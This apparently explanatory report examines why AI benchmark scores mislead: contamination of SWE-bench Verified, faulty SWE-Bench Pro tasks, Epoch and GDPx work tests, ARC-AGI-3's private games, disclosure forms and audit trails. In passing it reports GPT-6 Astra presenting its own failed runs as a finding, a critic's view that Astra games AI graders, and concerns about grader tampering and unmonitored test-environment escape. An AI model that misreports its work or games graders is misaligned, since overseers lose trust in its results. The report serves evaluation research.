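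This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the items or their solutions. OpenAI concluded that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". The evidence supports abandoning the test, but OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorized, so it doesn't show how much exposure added to the models' scores or to the six-point rise.

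It also doesn't show that anyone optimised for SWE-bench Verified. Developers have good reasons to train on public code, and the benchmark's projects are among the best-known Python software. OpenAI's questions tested only for memorisation of the benchmark's own items, so they would not have revealed that a developer had trained on thousands of similar bug reports, as one might have.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its investigation had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

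Among these faults, strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while weak tests raise them by accepting incomplete ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Because the faults can shift scores in either direction, simply adding or subtracting 30% can't correct a model's score.

### Tests built by someone else

Independent organisations can avoid some of these problems by writing their own tests and running every model themselves. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some were private tests that the center had built with universities and other agencies. The American models led on most of the 19.

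Testing all the models under similar conditions prevents each developer from choosing the conditions that most favor its own model. But a model that does well on public tests and worse on a government's private ones may simply be weaker at the skills the government chose to test. The agency also had a political interest in how American and Chinese models compared, although this doesn't make its measurements wrong.

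Epoch AI moved further from the usual benchmark format by giving models tasks from its own work. In its October 2026 round, it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of requirements a model meets on a list that Epoch would apply to a human employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

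The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

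*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November round that included newer versions of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on it, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

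This could be because OpenAI had prepared Astra more heavily for the benchmarks in the index, or because the two models are good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous versions of Astra and Fable overall index scores of 166 and 164. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Two models with the same average can differ a lot on a job that uses only some of the skills included in that average.

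Astra may also have a real weakness that most benchmarks miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. Ordinary benchmarks usually state the task much more precisely than colleagues at a research group would, so they give a model little chance to misunderstand it.

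Having only 11 tasks adds uncertainty to the 17-point lead. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The lead would then be a little more than twice the standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Epoch's staff also graded the work by hand against their own standards, and another organisation might give less weight to chart design and more to calculation.

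GDPx, a different test of professional work, put the models in the opposite order. It has 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it described the model as bad at software engineering. Part of Astra's lead came from tasks on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, where it scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If the 11 areas counted equally, this difference would add about 2.6 points to Astra's lead.

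The 17-point difference is therefore good evidence that the index is a poor guide to which model would be more useful at Epoch, but weak evidence that either developer optimised for the benchmarks. To investigate whether either did, Epoch would need benchmark-style items and realistic tasks that test the same skill, and ideally versions of each model from before and after the suspected optimisation.

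### Comparing two models

Preparation distorts a comparison only if it helps one model more than the other. If two models both lose 12 points on a fresh version of a test, their original scores were too high, but their order and the gap between them were accurate. If the model with a 5-point lead on the public test loses 8 points and the other loses none, the leader falls 3 points behind.

Whether a lead appears on several tests therefore matters more to a buyer than its size on one. Fable's lead over Astra appears on Epoch's tasks, disappears on the index and reverses on GDPx. It also depends on the effort setting. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort but that the leading models all tied at 62 when Fable used the next setting down. The choice between these models depends mainly on the buyer's work and budget.

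### Reading progress over time

Scores can change because ability changed or because something else that affects them did, such as preparation for the test. If preparation added 10 points to both last year's score and this year's, both scores are too high, but the difference between them still reflects the improvement in ability. If preparation added nothing last year and 10 points this year, only 15 points of a 25-point rise come from improved ability.

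During 2025 and 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in six months, while the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Neither increase is a reliable measure of how fast models were improving, because SWE-bench Verified scores were already close to the limit set by its faulty items, and agents could look up the human fixes while taking SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the 57-point rise may still reflect real progress, but the published scores can't show how much.

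Benchmarks made from real work can also change over time. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task made sense for finding out what models still couldn't do, but removing tasks a model can do lowers its average score. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, average scores could stay flat while models take over more of its work.

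Scores can shift even on a combined index. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on Epoch's index, while Mantell and Stewart implied a score of 166 by saying it had tied with Gemini 4 Argon. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of progress.

### Judging whether a model is dangerous

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to help track dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. When the question is whether a model could cause serious harm, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high.

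Suppose a company will add stronger safeguards once a model can solve half the tasks in a hacking test. A model scores 55%, and the company suspects 10 of those points came from practice on similar tasks. Subtracting them would be risky, because practice on realistic hacking tasks may have taught the model to hack, and an attacker would benefit from that skill wherever it came from. The company would have a better reason to discount the score if it found the model had memorized the answers.

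Suppose a model scores 40%. It may lack the ability, or the harness may have cut its replies short or discarded its reasoning, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did. An attacker can try many harnesses and keep the best. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is safe unless the evaluator has tried hard to get its best performance.

Faulty tests can also hide ability. If a quarter of the tasks reject correct solutions, a model that can solve two-thirds of the tasks will score only 50%, assuming the faults are spread evenly. The company in the example would then add its safeguards much later than it intended. An unfamiliar format can also hide ability, as it did for the small model whose diagnoses were worse than guesses until it practised the format.

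When a test measures good behaviour, an inflated score can make a model look safer than it is. A developer could see which requests a public safety test includes and train the model to refuse those. It might then release a model that still helps with harmful requests in other forms.

Mowshowitz quotes the organisers of the GDPx alignment tasks, who say that much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Both habits are valuable, but Mowshowitz considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it pursues what a grader will reward instead of what the user meant. The test may have measured those two habits accurately and still be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

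## Test design and reporting rules that limit the effect

Benchmark organisers can limit benchmark-specific optimisation, but each remedy addresses only some of the ways developers raise scores. Submission limits and the Ladder mechanism slow adaptive overfitting, giving every model the same practice evens out task familiarity, and penalties for wrong answers reduce the benefit of guessing. Organisers can also withhold items, replace them, standardise the test conditions, or ask developers to report how they obtained a score.

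### Private games that differ from the public ones

If organisers make a private set in the same way as the public one, a developer can still prepare for it with data that resembles the public set. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to prevent this. Its 110 private games use a wider range of rules than its 25 public ones, with little overlap, so even a million variations on the public games would cover few of the private games' rules.

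To keep its games different from one another, *ARC-AGI-3* also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if two games each need a 100-line program but a single 100-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

ARC Prize keeps all public-set scores off its official leaderboard because it can't tell whether a system's designers have studied the public games. Developers can instead report these scores on its separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Entries there must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize checks few of them.

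These rules make it pointless to memorise the public games or build a harness around them. However, all the games share a 64-by-64 grid, a few controls, no instructions and levels that build on earlier ones. A developer could generate thousands of varied games with these features and train on them. ARC Prize wants to discount gains from such training "to the extent possible", but has no direct way to detect the training.

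One indirect safeguard is to favour models from companies that earn more than $10 million a month from them. ARC Prize reasons that paying customers push these companies towards general ability. The protection is weak because a company can add puzzle games to its training data without making its products worse. The rule also excludes smaller developers.

The semi-private games could also leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the games, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking gap could mean a leak. But the gap also shrinks when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, as the best models now do, so it has become hard to interpret.

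Making a test like this is expensive. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. If each person attended once, the participation fees alone totaled roughly $56,000 to $68,000. Six months after launch, a model scored 99.9% on the semi-private games.

### Whether outsiders can trust a secret test

Nobody outside the organisation that holds a secret test can check it for faulty items or find out which mistakes a model made. OpenAI did not build SWE-Bench Pro, and could find its broken tasks only because 731 of the benchmark's tasks were public. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also argues that a private test stays useful only while its owner is willing to maintain it.

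In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which organisers publish a benchmark's design but hide its content. By "design" they mean only what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The hidden content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rule.

Their main model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the questions. But the SAT supports a large coaching industry, because students can practise the published format. Secret questions and published specifications make a test more trustworthy but do not prevent this kind of preparation.

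The organiser's independence also matters. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software on secret images, and any company can submit an algorithm. NIST has no product to sell, and it publishes error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Scale AI runs a private leaderboard called SEAL but also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may share patterns with Scale AI's tests. That could give its customers an advantage, which would be less fair than letting everyone see the test format.

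Hiding which scoring rule will apply could reduce optimisation further. Truong and colleagues cite economic research in which an organiser announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. If developers know that a leaderboard will give 90% of the weight to either programming or writing, but not which one, they have a reason to prepare for both. The research finds that this can work better than any fully disclosed rule if developers dislike risk and know better than the organiser which skill they can improve with the least effort.

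Scoring weights would be hard to keep secret. If a model scores 80 in programming, 60 in writing and 78 overall, anyone can work out that programming counts for 90% of the overall score. To prevent this, the organiser would have to hide the separate scores or change the weights each time, and either would make the results less informative. Hiding the scoring rule also conflicts with Kalai and colleagues' proposal to tell models the penalty for a wrong answer, so that they can decide when to decline to answer.

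Some people would prefer to publish everything. Stanford's HELM, a collection of language-model tests, publishes nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, which lets anyone check its results but also lets developers train on its questions. Supporters of full openness would address this by continually adding new tests.

An outside auditor with access to the secret items seems a better solution to faulty tests. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics, but they review its general policy, not individual results. Software could do some of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that examine each task for problems such as unstated assumptions and unreliable grading. An organiser could run a tool like this on its private items and publish the number of faults without revealing any questions.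 It could also release retired items so that outsiders could check old scores.

### New questions in an old format

Replacing the questions works well against memorised answers. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can choose problems published after a model's training ended.

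New questions in the same format don't remove the advantage of training on that format. For example, GSM8K's organisers could replace the question about Janet selling her ducks' eggs with one about a baker who gives away some loaves and sells the rest. A model trained on thousands of short word problems would keep almost all the benefit of that training, including its tendency to end with a number in the right form.

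Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates a test's questions, so that anyone can produce a new test. If evaluators generate the questions after a model is finished, the model can't have memorised them in training. However, the developer can run the same procedure before then to make a million practice problems that closely resemble the test questions.

Organisers could reduce this problem by keeping some of the generator's rules secret and changing irrelevant features of the test in each round. A model might have to answer in a sentence in one round and in a table in the next. A developer could still train for many formats, but this would be closer to teaching the model to follow instructions, which is useful elsewhere.

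The main drawback of using new questions each round is that scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable. To find out whether a newer model is better, the organisers have to run the older one on the new questions too, which is expensive and may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. New questions also don't stay new for long. Angulo and colleagues note that an agent with web access can find a benchmark on the day its makers publish it.

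### One harness or two

MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, has long had two divisions. In the closed division, all entrants run essentially the same model, so differences in speed come mainly from their systems. In the open division, entrants can use a different model or retrain the standard one, and they report what they changed. This split lets readers see what such changes achieve without confusing those results with the controlled comparison.

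A closed division for language models has to hold the harness constant rather than the model, since the test compares models. ARC Prize does something similar by giving separate scores for the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Its annual competition is stricter, because entries run without internet access on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

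Fixed conditions prevent a developer from gaining points by spending more during the test or by comparing its own tuned system with a rival's default one, but they don't limit what the developer does beforehand. For example, Frieder submitted some entries whose models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the 2025 winners had prepared with a huge collection of synthetic puzzles.

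Using the same harness for every developer can still favor some models. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, some models' scores drop more than others' when a harness discards their reasoning.

The Standard harness is also public, so a developer could train its model to write the kind of notes that the harness carries forward. The model's score would rise even if it were no better at learning the rules of a game. A company could also design its own memory feature with the benchmark in mind and then offer it to everyone. Chollet's condition that companies must not have developed such features for ARC-AGI-3 is hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely check why a company built something.

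Publishing both scores seems the best compromise, because readers can see how much the result depends on the harness, but it is expensive. At ARC Prize's listed prices, GPT-6 Astra's six Standard runs and six adapter runs cost about $359,000 in total. Few independent evaluators could afford this for every new model.

### What to report with a score

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that developers or evaluators would publish with each score. It has four fields:

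- Evaluation strata are the groups of items within a test, such as common and rare diseases. The form asks for a separate score for each, because a good average can hide failure on one group.
- The elicitation budget covers the harness and its version, the spending or token limit, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose between them.
- Contamination controls cover each of the five types described earlier. The possible entries are "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" and "not applicable".
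- Regeneration records whether other people can produce new items with the same procedure.

Allowing "unknown" as an answer makes the form easier to complete honestly, because an outside evaluator can't inspect a company's training data and so can't rule out that it included the test. An evaluator who writes "unknown" is supposed to explain whether the answer is impossible to verify, confidential, or unchecked. If many evaluators write "unknown" in the same place, readers can see what information the developer needs to provide.

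One sample form, for a medical test like the earlier hospital example, shows how easily people can claim too much. It lists answers found during the run as "controlled" because the evaluators turned off the network and read the transcripts. But nobody monitored whether the model had broken out of its test environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown", and the checking software flags it.

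Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents to find out how much developers and evaluators already disclose. The study's results are based on 38 of these: 12 developers' reports on their models, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text.

About five of the documents (13%) gave full details of the elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned some part of it. None of the 12 developers' reports gave full details. Of all the documents, 39% gave separate scores for groups of items, and 11% gave full information about regeneration. No document addressed all five types of contamination.

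The coders often disagreed, so these percentages are approximate. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight things they coded. When one coder repeated some of the work, agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.84.

The lowest values overstate the coders' disagreement. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same answer 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because they almost always found nothing. They disagreed more seriously about elicitation, giving the same answer for only 48% of the documents. In 11 cases, only one coder thought the document identified the harness well enough. One of the study's authors settled all 11 as partial disclosure, and a more generous rule might have produced a figure above 13%. The finding that no document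 covered all five types is more secure, because it doesn't depend much on how strictly the coders judged disclosure.

Developers can lie on the form, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the answers. The form also has no field that directly covers two facts that matter for benchmark-specific optimisation: whether the developer trained on lookalike data, and how many versions of the model it tested before choosing which score to publish. Both would be easy for a developer to report. OpenAI's statement that it had trained an early version of o3 on about 300 public ARC puzzles shows that a company can disclose this kind of information without revealing its whole training set.

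### Audit trails and official guidance

A disclosure form describes how someone ran a test, but readers also need to know whether the test was sound. Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Leaderboard organisers would publish how they reviewed the items, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they limited leaks and how uncertain the scores are. If some items are more reliable than the rest, the organisers would also publish a separate score for the more reliable ones.

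The second score could matter a lot. Suppose two models each solve 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so both score 80%. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks. If one model solved 20 of those and 380 of the other 418, it would score 91% with the faulty tasks excluded. If the other model solved 60 of the faulty tasks, perhaps because it had memorized the original fixes, and 340 of the rest, it would score only 81%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

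Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't report scores for other companies' models or say how it had built or checked the test. Because the test is private, rivals can't easily optimise for it, but customers can't tell whether OpenAI trained its own model for it.

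An audit trail mainly helps with faulty items and leaked answers, and does little to limit gains from practice on the test format. Detailed review also takes a lot of engineers' time, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Two government agencies and OpenAI have published guidance on related problems. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2025 publication by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that distinguishes finding the answers during a test from tampering with the grader. Isolating the test environment helps prevent models from finding answers, and better grading software helps prevent tampering. The UK AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments, also in 2025. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluations calls for reporting the harness, tools, elicitation methods and checks on the results.

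### Reading one published score

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A reader could assess this claim by asking these questions in order.

1. Which items did the model take? It played the 55 semi-private games. If it had played the public ones, the score would mean very little.

2. Could the answers have leaked? ARC Prize had already sent these games to OpenAI's servers when it tested earlier models, under an agreement that the company would not keep them. If the solutions had reached the training data, the score would no longer show that Astra could work out new rules. The same model's 62.7% on the Standard harness is some evidence against this, because a model that had memorised the solutions should not need its earlier reasoning to repeat them.

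3. Which harness did the testers use? They used the Provider Adapter, so a reader who wants to compare Astra with models tested on the Standard harness should use its 62.7% instead.

4. How many results did OpenAI have to choose from? ARC Prize ran the adapter once at each of six effort settings, and OpenAI quoted the highest score. The average of the six was 98.3%, so choosing the best added less than two points. With the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the choice would have mattered far more.

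5. What does the scoring rule leave out? It counts moves but not money or thinking time. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Someone who needs cheap results should give the score less weight.

6. Did the developer train the model for this kind of task? ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't say. If OpenAI used thousands of similar games, the score shows that Astra is very good at such games. If it used none, the score is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules. Only OpenAI can settle this.

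7. Is the reader's own work similar? ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A company that wants help with loosely defined projects should look for a test closer to its own work, such as Epoch's, on which Astra averaged 65%.

With these answers, OpenAI could narrow its claim to say that GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own memory features, solved nearly all of a hidden set of puzzle games about as efficiently as a typical person, but at a much higher cost and after an unknown amount of practice on similar games.
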